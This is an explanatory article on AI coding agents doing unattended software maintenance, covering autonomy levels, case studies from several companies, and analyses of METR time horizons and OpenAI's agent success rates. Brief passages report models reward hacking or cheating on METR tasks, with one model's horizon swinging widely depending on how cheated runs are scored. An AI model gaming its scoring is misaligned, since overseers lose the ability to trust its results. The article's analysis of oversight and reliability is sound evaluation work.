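# Letting AI agents maintain software unattended: how long they can work, what they miss and what oversight they need

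## What software maintenance involves and where a person can step out

Software maintenance keeps a program useful after its first release. It includes correcting faults, adapting the code when the systems around it change, adding small features and removing code nobody needs. Programmers used to do all of this work, but AI agents now do a growing share. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read files, edit code, run commands and act on the results. Some agents stop after suggesting a change. Others release the change to users without asking anyone first, and a few restart servers without asking.

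### One fault, from report to repair

At 08:48 one day in September 2026, a support engineer at the security company Abnormal reported that a customer's dashboard kept coming up empty when the customer searched it. The engineer filed the report in a tracker, the database where a team lists faults and requests. Programmers call each entry an issue or a ticket.

The first step is triage, which means deciding whether the issue is real, whether it duplicates another, how urgent it is, whether it is worth fixing and who should handle it. At Abnormal, an agent named Nora starts this research by itself, reading the ticket and its linked tickets, transcripts of customer calls, internal wiki pages and the code. On one ticket, it had posted a comment by 09:02 saying that the code needed changing and listing three possible fixes, of which it recommended the smallest. Many tickets don't need a code change.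 In Abnormal's first pilot, at least 6 of 16 tickets needed none, and one of its teams found that 80 to 90 percent of its tickets needed only an explanation to the customer.

Next, someone has to reproduce the fault (make it happen on purpose) and diagnose it (find the cause). Abnormal's account doesn't describe reproduction. The recommended fix was small. A helper function that already carried one parameter had to carry two more. Causes are often further from the error. *Your agent can't fix what it can't see*, by Sentry, which sells error monitoring, gives an illustrative example of an online shop whose checkout times out after 30 seconds. An agent that saw only the error would retry the payment or allow it more time. The cause is two services away, where a database update deleted an index (a structure that lets the database find rows without reading the whole table). Without the index,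 a stock check that used to take 200 milliseconds takes 28 seconds.

At 12:29 Nora attached a plan to the dashboard ticket that named the two files to edit, the command to run the tests and the team that should review the change. A coding agent then wrote the fix in under eight minutes inside a sandbox, a sealed-off working environment, and added seven tests. A test is a short program that runs a piece of the code and checks the result. Tests guard against regressions, where a change breaks something that used to work. Most teams automatically build the program and run its tests on every proposed change, a practice called continuous integration.

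The fix was a pull request, a proposed change to the code that others can check before they accept it. The on-call engineer, who was on duty for faults, marked it ready for review at 12:38 and gave the first approval two minutes later. A colleague gave the second at 13:34. The pull request was merged, or made part of the main version of the code, at 13:35. The people who are responsible for a codebase and decide what to merge are called its maintainers. The new version was deployed, or put on the machines that customers use, with the regular release, and the on-call engineer closed the ticket at 16:06.

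During these seven hours, people reported the fault, marked the change ready, decided whether to merge it and closed the ticket, although Abnormal counts only the merge decision in its summary. Under the company's own rules, somebody also approves the plan before any code is written. The remaining job after deployment is to watch error counts and complaints and, if something has gone wrong, to write another fix or do a rollback, which returns the running system to its earlier version. Abnormal's account ends at 16:06, without showing whether the fix held.

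### Four levels of autonomy

A person can step out of this sequence at several points, and each exit removes a judgement that somebody used to make.

| Level | What the agent does without asking | Judgement that no person makes any more |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposes | Investigates, writes a change, opens a pull request | What the cause probably is and which repair to try |
| 2. Merges | Accepts the change into the main version | Whether the change is right and belongs in the codebase |
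| 3. Deploys | Puts the new version in front of users | Whether to release now, and who should be watching |
| 4. Acts on production | Restarts, reconfigures or rolls back running systems | Whether the live system needs the intervention and can bear its side effects |

An unattended change is one that an agent merges, deploys or makes in production without a person's approval, so the term covers levels 2 to 4. The level depends more on the kind of change than on the agent. For example, the same agent may merge spelling corrections on its own but wait for two people to approve changes to the login code.

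### Level 1: the agent proposes

Abnormal says it works entirely at this level. Its agent, Nora, has researched more than 18,000 tickets. Since late April 2026, engineers have merged over 360 of Nora's pull requests, each with a person's approval, and the monthly count rose from 14 in May to 100 in September. An initial one-week pilot had produced 19 pull requests, none of which fixed its ticket on the first try. The company now opens pull requests sparingly because they take more effort to review than Nora's research takes to read. Nearly half of the pull requests that people asked for were merged, while most of those triggered by an automatic rule never got a human review.

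Merge rates also depended on the kind of ticket. Abnormal's four strongest projects, all from internal engineering teams, merged 61 to 82 percent of their pull requests. Its project for customer issues merged 18.6 percent, since most of those tickets needed a product manager to refine the requirements first. These rates don't measure the quality of the code, though, because people had read almost none of the pull requests that Abnormal closed without merging.

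Snowflake, a data company, describes an agent that repairs its internal data pipelines, the chains of jobs that move and transform data. Failures used to page a member of staff, sometimes at two in the morning. Now the agent reads the logs, looks for the likely cause, tests a fix and opens a pull request, on average less than 16 minutes after the system detects the failure, though a person still decides what ships. Snowflake reports hundreds of merged pull requests and more than 500 improved pipelines over five months. It doesn't say how many proposals people rejected, and its post also promotes a product line, so the claim of speed is better supported than any claim of quality.

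Neither company needs a developer to watch the agent while it works; a new ticket or a failed job starts it. Several vendors now sell this arrangement. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* describes saved instructions that run on a schedule, when another program calls them, or in response to an event in GitHub, the site where many teams keep their code. In one example, a weekly run checks recently merged changes for outdated documentation and opens corrections for an editor. Another copies each change in one software library to the equivalent library in a different programming language. At Cursor, which makes a code editor, Pertschuk, Kaplan and Ma list chat messages, new issues and incident alarms among the triggers. GitHub suggests agents for continuous triage, documentation, simplification and testing. The public preview that GitHub (2026) opened in June scans all proposed changes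 for threats before applying them.

AI Central's *Building Around the Builders* identifies a drawback of running agents on a schedule. A developer working with an agent interactively keeps checking what it opens and writes, but nobody does this during a scheduled run. The reviewer of the pull request may then be the first person to look at any of it.

### Level 2: the agent merges

Review becomes the bottleneck as the number of proposed changes grows. At the financial company Imprint, the median review took about 33 minutes two years ago and now takes 77, according to *Speeding up code review with `small-change`* (2026). The post lists four reasons for review: experienced engineers teach others, reviewers catch errors, they catch malicious changes, and Imprint's compliance rules require an independent human reviewer for some of its code. An agent that approves changes can take over checking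 for errors and some of the checking for malicious changes. Teaching has to happen separately, and Imprint wants to do it over batches of changes. A human must still review the code covered by the compliance rules unless those rules change.

Imprint therefore lets an agent approve only small changes. Imprint counts a change as small if it has fewer than 1,000 lines, raises no serious finding from the automatic reviewer, doesn't edit shared libraries, and comes from an author with at least ten earlier merges in that part of the code. Teams can exclude sensitive paths, such as a service that moves money. If a small change causes an error, staff are to treat it as a failure of the system and improve the checks.

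Anthropic's Claude Code team, whose coding agent writes about 90 percent of its own code, goes further and lets some changes merge without human approval. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describe one set of agents that looks for bugs and a separate security review. An unresolved finding from either blocks the merge. A classifier then decides how many people must approve the change. According to @IT's Japanese summary of the post, *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, documentation, wording, internal features and additions that can be switched off need no human approver if the automatic checks pass. Ordinary product changes need one, and the riskiest code needs two.

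From June to September, the team's merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40 percent. These are a vendor's figures about its own product, and they don't separate out the pull requests merged without human approval. The revert rate also includes only faults that someone noticed and chose to undo. The loss of shared knowledge is harder to measure. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps the whole codebase in mind.

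Other companies are also starting to offer AI approval of code changes, with some caution. Anthropic now sells an approving agent that follows a policy file written by the customer. It advises most customers to run the agent in observe-only mode first, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026). In February, InfoQ (2026) reported GitHub's assurance that its agentic workflows would keep people involved in approving pull requests. By September, GitHub had announced that a related product, Copilot code review, could approve pull requests itself, though the feature is off by default (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026).

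### Level 3: the agent deploys

For some teams, a merge triggers deployment immediately, so levels 2 and 3 are the same. Ulrich, in *How a beagle-shaped AI agent ships code to madewithvuejs.com*, describes a two-person website that works this way. Its agent, Milly, reads the production errors every evening and follows the same steps for each bug. It reproduces the fault, writes a test and confirms that the test fails, writes the fix, runs all the tests, merges, deploys, checks the live site and files a report. The test has to fail first because a test that passes on the broken code can't show whether the fix worked. People close the tickets, and the agent may not write to production data, touch credentials or change the server configuration.

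Ulrich defends this freedom by pointing to the low stakes: the site has automatic backups, holds no user data except submissions, and can reverse everything. His post appeared on Sentry's blog, but Sentry also says there that a system which detects, fixes, deploys and monitors its own patches without people is "not something you should build today". People merge 46 percent of the pull requests from Sentry's repair agent, up from 41 percent six months earlier. Both positions are tenable, since mistakes do less harm in a showcase for hobby projects than in a payment system.

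Larger companies claim more autonomy for their agents than they have put into practice. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, has a product for coding agents called Bluebox. In TechTarget's *Dynatrace execs dish details on Bluebox autonomous AI*, the company's founder, Bernd Greifeneder, says that Bluebox takes the human completely out of the loop. According to the product page, Dynatrace's *bluebox*, however, it "never pushes a fix on its own". It traces a production fault to the code responsible and files an issue with the evidence, and the customer or the customer's coding agent takes the next step. In the travel-booking example in Stephan and Kreuzberger's *AI-driven software delivery with Kiro, AWS DevOps Agent and Bluebox by Dynatrace*, people review each change before it merges. An analyst's briefing, theCUBE Research's *Dynatrace BlueBox Targets the Enterprise AI Production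 Gap with Runtime-Aware Autonomous Development*, also describes human approval as a requirement today and autonomy as the long-term aim.

Greifeneder told TechTarget that no customer had yet moved from assisted to autonomous work, because core applications are too large and too critical. He advises starting with a small new application. On this evidence, Bluebox is a level 1 product that aims to reach level 3, unless a customer attaches a coding agent that has permission to merge and deploy.

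### Level 4: the agent acts on running systems

Many repairs involve no code. Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, offers an agent for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping live systems running. Microsoft says the agent can run any action available from Azure's command line. In a Microsoft demonstration, the agent compares response times with a baseline it has learned, detects a bad deployment and switches back to the healthy version without human approval.

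Microsoft's *Run Modes*, part of the product's documentation, describes two modes. In Review mode, the agent proposes an action, such as a restart that may cause 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and an administrator approves or denies it. In Autonomous mode, it acts and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, and two to four weeks of observation before a team switches the actions it always approves to Autonomous. Yet incident response plans default to Autonomous, so a team that doesn't change the setting gets level 4 where Microsoft advises against it. Review mode also covers only infrastructure commands, so the agent sends emails and chat posts without approval.

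A restart doesn't create a pull request, so the tests and reviews that protect levels 2 and 3 can't check it. An agent also doesn't have to move through the levels in order. Milly deploys code but isn't allowed to change a server's configuration, and the Azure agent can swap versions of a program even if it wrote none of the code.

### Why maintenance differs from a single coding task

In software maintenance, each change becomes the starting point for the next, so a clumsy workaround can pass every test and still make later changes slower to write and easier to get wrong. Programmers call this extra work technical debt. Coding exercises don't reveal it because each one starts from a fixed copy of a codebase and ends with a score, and nobody builds on the result.

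Faults can also surface long after the change that caused them. In a small, well-documented case from Ulrich, Milly rebuilt the site's submission form. Milly routinely runs all the tests and checks the live site, but two bugs still got through. One cut off project descriptions on the owners' screen and did no lasting harm. The other was discovered the following week. The form accepted up to 2,024 characters in fields that the database limited to 2,000, so entries over the database limit failed without notifying the person submitting. The site lost eight submissions before the agent found and fixed the mismatch. The width of a database column is a typical unspecified requirement, which a change must satisfy even though neither the issue nor the tests state it.

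A fault that goes unnoticed for a week is harder to fix in a busy repository than on a quiet website. Osmani, Lunt and Wang counted more than 30,000 changes a day to Anthropic's main repository in September, up from about 2,500 in May. At that rate, about 200,000 more changes arrive within a week. Someone then has to work out which change caused the fault, and undoing that change may break later ones that depend on it.

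### A billing service

Suppose a company's billing service receives 40 tickets a month. Of these, 24 would take a developer under 30 minutes, 12 would take one to four hours, and 4 would take longer. The company might be tempted to let an agent merge its own fixes for the 24 shortest tickets, have it propose fixes for the next 12, and leave the 4 longest to people.

However, the time a change takes is a poor guide to its risk. Correcting a typo on the payment page and changing how the service rounds tax might each take ten minutes, but the tax change alters every invoice. If the rounding is wrong and the first complaint arrives when customers close their books at the end of the month, up to 39 other changes may have been made since. The plan also assumes that an agent can finish a half-hour ticket nearly every time.

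## Estimating how long a task an agent can finish

The best-known estimate of how long a task an agent can finish comes from METR, a research non-profit. METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is the working time a skilled person would need. METR published its latest measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

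A 50 percent horizon is the task length at which an agent fails as often as it succeeds. A team that merges without review needs to know the length at which the agent almost never fails, so a 50 percent horizon of a working week doesn't show that the agent can be trusted with even a half-hour billing ticket. Estimating that shorter length from the 50 percent horizon requires a formula, a second data point and some assumptions that the data barely test.

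### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives examples from the suite METR used until the November update. The easiest tasks are questions about the syntax of a programming language, which take seconds. Speeding up a tool that tests trading strategies takes a programmer about eight hours. The hardest tasks, such as fixing the control algorithm of a four-wheeled robot, take about 30 hours.

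METR gets these times by paying people to do the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, who generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent and try to finish quickly. About four people attempt each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, a kind of average that one very slow person can't raise much. For 29 percent of the tasks, it has no valid measurement, for example because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead.

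The agent then attempts each task six times, and the scoring program marks each run as a pass or a fail. METR's staff also look for reward hacks (runs in which the agent passed without doing the work as intended) and re-score them where necessary.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

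$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-b(\log_2 h - \log_2 t))}$$

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task's human time, h is the 50% horizon and b is the slope. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 0.8. Because the formula uses logarithms, only ratios of times matter. Halving a task's time adds b to the logarithm of the odds of success, whether from eight hours to four or from eight minutes to four.

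Nothing known about how agents work requires the curve to have this shape. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the method to a collection of mathematical puzzles solved by programming and treats the curve as a convenient form. It argues that the resulting horizons summarise one benchmark and depend on the tasks and on the people who set the human times.

An agent with a 50 percent success rate may also succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range that includes its estimated horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 passed every run on about a third of the tasks, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A maintainer who reruns an agent on a failed ticket will therefore often see it fail again.

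### What changed in November 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models for abilities that bear on automating AI research, and warn in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an account by MIT Technology Review, reports that some of the new tasks are estimated to take humans far longer than any in the old suite. Others are more open-ended and have no simple test of success.

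The length of task that agents can finish is still growing exponentially where a program can score the work. Faisal puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Newsroom America attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. The method works best when a machine can check the answer immediately, and is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to become clear.

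The models did worse when the task called for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has written sceptically about AI forecasts, welcomed the more creative tests and said the weak results on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him.

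Maintenance involves both kinds of work. Fixing a bug that already has a failing test is close to the tasks on which agents improve fastest. Deciding whether an issue deserves a fix, or which of three possible fixes suits the codebase, is closer to the other kind. But grading philosophy is very different from triage, so METR's result is a reason to test an agent's judgement on real tickets, not a substitute for that test.

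### How the estimates grew and lost precision

METR's earlier measurements show how it reached week-long tasks. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table gives four of its values for leading models, with GPT-4 as the starting point, and the figure Lee reports for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

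| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

In March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, so the January values differ somewhat from later ones. The trend doesn't depend on such details. Since 2019 the horizon has doubled about every 196 days. On the new suite, it doubled every 131 days counting only models since 2023, and every 89 days counting only those since 2024. When news reports give different doubling times for the same chart, they are often using different starting dates.

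Horizon estimates for individual models depend much more on the choice of tasks. The same GPT-5 model had a horizon of 138 minutes on the old suite and 214 minutes on the new one, a rise of 55 percent, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. METR attributes most of these shifts to the new mix of tasks and to random variation between runs.

Estimates are least precise for the longest time horizons. METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't to estimate its horizon, and METR was running out of tasks the best models couldn't do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took contractors eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate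 for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. By May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it had put a notice on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Adding longer tasks can raise that limit, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more, and few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to make one. The November suite includes longer tasks, but their times are estimates. A horizon of "about a working week" is therefore less reliable as an exact length than as evidence that agents can now do much longer tasks.

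Cheating adds another source of error. In June 2026 METR arrived at three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours), depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. Someone who wants working software should count a cheated run as a failure, which can only lower the estimate.

### From half the time to nearly every time

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50 percent success is a low bar and that METR has no data at 95 or 99 percent. METR says it stops at 80 percent because measuring a 99 percent horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would be sensitive to faulty tasks. If one task in a hundred has a broken scoring program, an agent that makes no mistakes still scores only 99 percent.

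The logistic curve allows an extrapolation, but calculating its slope requires two points and the working-week figure is only one. The example here therefore uses Claude Mythos Preview, for which METR estimated a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

An 80 percent success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Going from 16 hours to 3 hours 6 minutes shortens the task by a factor of 5.16, or 2.37 halvings, so the slope b is 1.39 divided by 2.37, or 0.585. A 95 percent success rate means odds of 19 to 1. The logarithm of 19 is 2.94, which at this slope takes 5.03 halvings and shortens the task from 16 hours to about 29 minutes. A 99 percent success rate means odds of 99 to 1, which takes 7.85 halvings and shortens the task to about 4 minutes.

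So an agent with a headline figure of two working days would reach 95 percent success only on tasks of half an hour, and 99 percent only on tasks of four minutes. These estimates extrapolate well beyond the tested data, and small changes to the inputs make a large difference. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the same model an 80 percent horizon of 4 hours rather than 3 hours 6 minutes, which would raise the 95 percent length to 51 minutes and the 99 percent length to 10 minutes. The 50 percent horizon of 16 hours is also only a lower bound. If it were really 32 hours and the 80 percent horizon stayed at 3 hours 6 minutes, the curve would be flatter and the 99 percent length would drop to 50 seconds, so a higher headline figure can go with a worse forecast for short tasks.

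| Human time for the task | 50% at 16 h, 80% at 3 h 06 min | 50% at 16 h, 80% at 4 h | 50% at 32 h, 80% at 3 h 06 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 99.0% | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| 15 minutes | 97.1% | 98.5% | 94.7% |
| 30 minutes | 94.9% | 97.0% | 92.2% |
| 1 hour | 91.2% | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| 2 hours | 85.3% | 88.9% | 83.8% |
| 4 hours | 76.3% | 80.0% | 77.5% |
| 8 hours | 64.2% | 66.7% | 69.5% |

Suppose the billing service's 24 short tickets take 15 minutes each. At the first column's failure rate of 2.9 percent, the agent would make 0.7 bad fixes a month. The other two columns give 0.4 and 1.3. If tickets fail independently, the first column's rate gives about an even chance that all 24 fixes are right in a given month. For the 12 medium-length tickets, at two hours each, the first column gives 1.8 failures a month, and for the 4 long ones, at eight hours each, 1.4.

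Whether 0.7 bad fixes a month is acceptable depends on what the fixes touch and how many of the failures somebody notices. METR's scores don't show how many failures would be noticed, because each run is scored only as a pass or a fail. A run in which the agent gave up counts the same as one in which it delivered a plausible but wrong fix, although giving up takes only a little of the billing team's time and a wrong fix changes invoices.

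METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons. If they do, and the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would grow from four minutes to half an hour in about ten months. But a longer 50% horizon doesn't guarantee a longer one at higher reliability. When Claude Opus 4.5 set a record 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the older suite, its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The record therefore gave teams that need 80% reliability little reason to relax their rules.

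### What reanalyses of the data found

Part of the difference between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview may be noise. METR's original method fits a separate slope for each model. In a research note for METR, Alexander Barry tried one slope for all models. Nguyen and Fithian confirm that this predicts results on unseen tasks better on nearly every measure. With a common slope, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is the same for every model. The published ratios are about 11 for Opus 4.5 and 5 for Mythos Preview, so a common slope would change the 80% horizon of at least one of them, along with its 95% and 99% horizons.

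Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, then questioned METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for an agent by the same amount. Using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, they replaced this straight-line relationship with a spline, a curve that can bend to follow the data. In the fuller of their two versions, each task has its own difficulty, which depends on how long it takes a human, the family of similar tasks it belongs to and chance.

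The fitted difficulty curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an agent than a 3-minute one. Outside that range, difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, much as METR assumed. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller advance than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

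To check that the new curves weren't just fitting noise, they split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their estimates beat the common-slope version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models the margin of error was too wide to show an improvement.

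The billing service's 24 short tickets fall mostly inside the flat band. The calculation for Mythos Preview gave success rates of 99 percent for 4-minute tasks and 95 percent for 29-minute ones. That difference comes entirely from the calculation's slope, and Nguyen and Fithian find almost no slope in that range. If they're right, the two lengths should have nearly the same success rate, so the company can't make unattended merging much safer by restricting it to five-minute tickets. Their work doesn't settle what that rate is for the strongest models, because all the fitted curves nearly coincide for those.

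They also found that repeated runs resemble each other more than METR's formula implies. If each run were an independent draw from the fitted curve, all the runs of a given model on a given task would agree about 60 percent of the time, but they agreed 83 percent of the time. This fits METR's observation about GPT-5. Tickets that take a human the same time differ in ways that time doesn't capture, so a team that recorded which kinds its agent fails on could predict failures better from that record than from human completion time.

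None of this contradicts the exponential trend, and Nguyen and Fithian say they don't challenge it. When they left out human time and plotted a plain ability score for each model, the rescaled scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. So the order of the models and the pace of progress still hold, but the conversion into minutes is less certain. Nguyen and Fithian add that nothing guarantees a straight line for tasks longer than those measured so far, which matters for estimates of week-long horizons.

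Another check, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), was published nine days after METR's update and tested how errors in the human task times affect the results. METR treats the time for each task as exact, although it may come from a few people or from a guess. The check included this uncertainty in the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons changed more. Their confidence intervals widened by 14 percent, and counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put Mythos Preview's 95 percent length anywhere from 13 to 68 minutes.

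If METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger programmers, those tasks look shorter than they should, and the doubling time could be wrong. This possible bias remains untested because METR hasn't released the data. Witkin had already complained in January, in *Against the METR graph*, that the timings came from a small and biased sample of METR's peers. ErnestScribbler's results answer part of that complaint. Such a sample could distort the horizons a good deal but barely change the trend, provided the bias is similar for short and long tasks.

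### What a time horizon doesn't measure

An agent's time horizon is measured by how long tasks take a person, not by how long the agent can run by itself. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because agents often write the code in one go. An agent with a 16-hour horizon might finish a task that takes a person 16 hours in about an hour, or it might not finish at all. An agent that has been running for two days may have been stuck since the first hour.

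METR also doesn't add up the lengths of separate tasks. It treats a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The billing service's 40 tickets are therefore 40 short tasks, even if together they would take a developer a month, and the curve doesn't measure how one fix affects the next.

A curve showing that an agent succeeds less often on longer tasks doesn't show whether a team should break long tickets into short ones. The agent may fail four-hour tasks because it runs a small, steady risk of going wrong in every minute of work, called a hazard. Eight half-hour pieces would then carry the same total risk, but a check after each piece could catch an error early. Or it may fail because more of the four-hour tasks contain something it can't do, in which case one of the pieces will contain it too. Both explanations can produce the same curve. *Within-task hazards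 of AI agents* (2026), which reanalyses METR's two public sets of runs, argues that repeated runs of the same task can identify the hazard but the curves can't. It cautions that the data don't verify the assumptions this requires. A team can still run its agent several times on a few long tickets that people have already solved, to see whether it fails at the same place each time.

METR's tasks are also tidier than maintenance work. Witkin lists differences that METR described in its original paper: a program can score every task, no other agents interfere, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes have serious consequences in few of the tasks. Mistakes in a billing service do have serious consequences, and a fix for the tax-rounding ticket might pass every test that came with the ticket and still be wrong. METR says agents did worse on messier tasks and that their performance drops substantially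 when people judge the whole result instead of using an automatic score.

The difference that matters most for the billing service is knowledge of the code. METR designs its tasks so that a newcomer can do them, and it compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer with little or no prior context. The company's 15-minute estimate comes from developers who already know the service. Naam cites a gap of up to tenfold between the time a generally skilled programmer needs and the time an expert in the particular field needs. If the gap were tenfold here, a 15-minute ticket would be a 150-minute task on METR's scale. The success rate predicted by the curve for Mythos Preview would then fall from 97 to 83 percent, and the expected number of bad fixes among the 24 short tickets would rise from 0.7 to about 4 a month.

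Even that correction assumes that a newcomer's extra time accounts for everything the agent doesn't know, but some of that knowledge may not be written down in any ticket, test or documentation. Results from real work suggest a wide gap between predicted and actual success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by October the company's agents succeeded on an estimated 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours, while the curve for Mythos Preview predicts about 80 percent.

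## Correcting the estimate for work inside a company

OpenAI's 46 percent and the 80 percent that METR's curve predicts are for different kinds of work. METR uses tidy test tasks, while OpenAI counted requests its researchers gave coding agents during the working day, including unclear ones. A billing service's tickets are closer to OpenAI's requests, so a team planning unattended changes can start from OpenAI's numbers and ask how far they apply to its own code.

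### How OpenAI scored its agents

OpenAI described its method in September. The data cover agent use across its research organisation, which includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI agent acting as a classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI sorted the tasks by difficulty, using an estimate of how long each would have taken a person. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI's Codex agent by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, also estimates how long tasks would take a person, specifically an experienced one.

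OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. If researchers tend to abandon failing sessions without comment, leaving these tasks out makes the success rates look too high. The September graph also omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

In that report, a person had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November rates count only tasks that the agent finished without intervention, which is the right standard for unattended work. OpenAI updated its method between the two reports, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so the November figures can't be compared directly with those in the September graph.

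The success rate without intervention on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The rates for August to October differed widely by kind of work. The rates in the table come from OpenAI, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The last column is a rough analogy, and some categories may overlap.

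| Work at OpenAI | Success without intervention | Closest maintenance work |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | Watching a service after a release |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | Explaining a ticket that needs no code |
| Communication | 69% | Writing up findings |
| Analysis | 58% | Diagnosing a fault |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% | Changing internal tools |
| Launching training runs | 35% | Starting a deployment |
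| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% | Building test environments |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% | Changing code that customers depend on |

Inference and serving code runs finished models and delivers their answers to users. It is more specialised than a billing service, so its 25 percent rate doesn't predict the rate for invoice fixes. Still, it is the work most like changing a live product and has the lowest rate in the table, so a team that relied on the 46 percent average could badly misjudge such work.

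The classifier may also count a task as a success because nobody has found the mistakes in it yet. TechRadar reports that work that looked complete could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that researchers complained of "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone scales it up.

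### An 80% horizon of 16 minutes

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, converts these results into METR's terms. He puts the 80% horizon at OpenAI at about 16 minutes, after raising it to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools. He also derives an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes from a similar chart that Google released with its Gemini 4 Argon model, which covers only a single period.

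He then compares both figures with estimates based on benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark scores into one number, and among the models METR tested, a rise of about five points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. Extending that rule to newer models gives a horizon of nearly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times his figure, and a little over six hours for Google, 41 times his figure.

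OpenAI's two time bands allow a rough check, because two points are enough to fit METR's logistic curve. The calculation here represents each band by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 2 hours 50 minutes for one and 5 hours 40 minutes for the other.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
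| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

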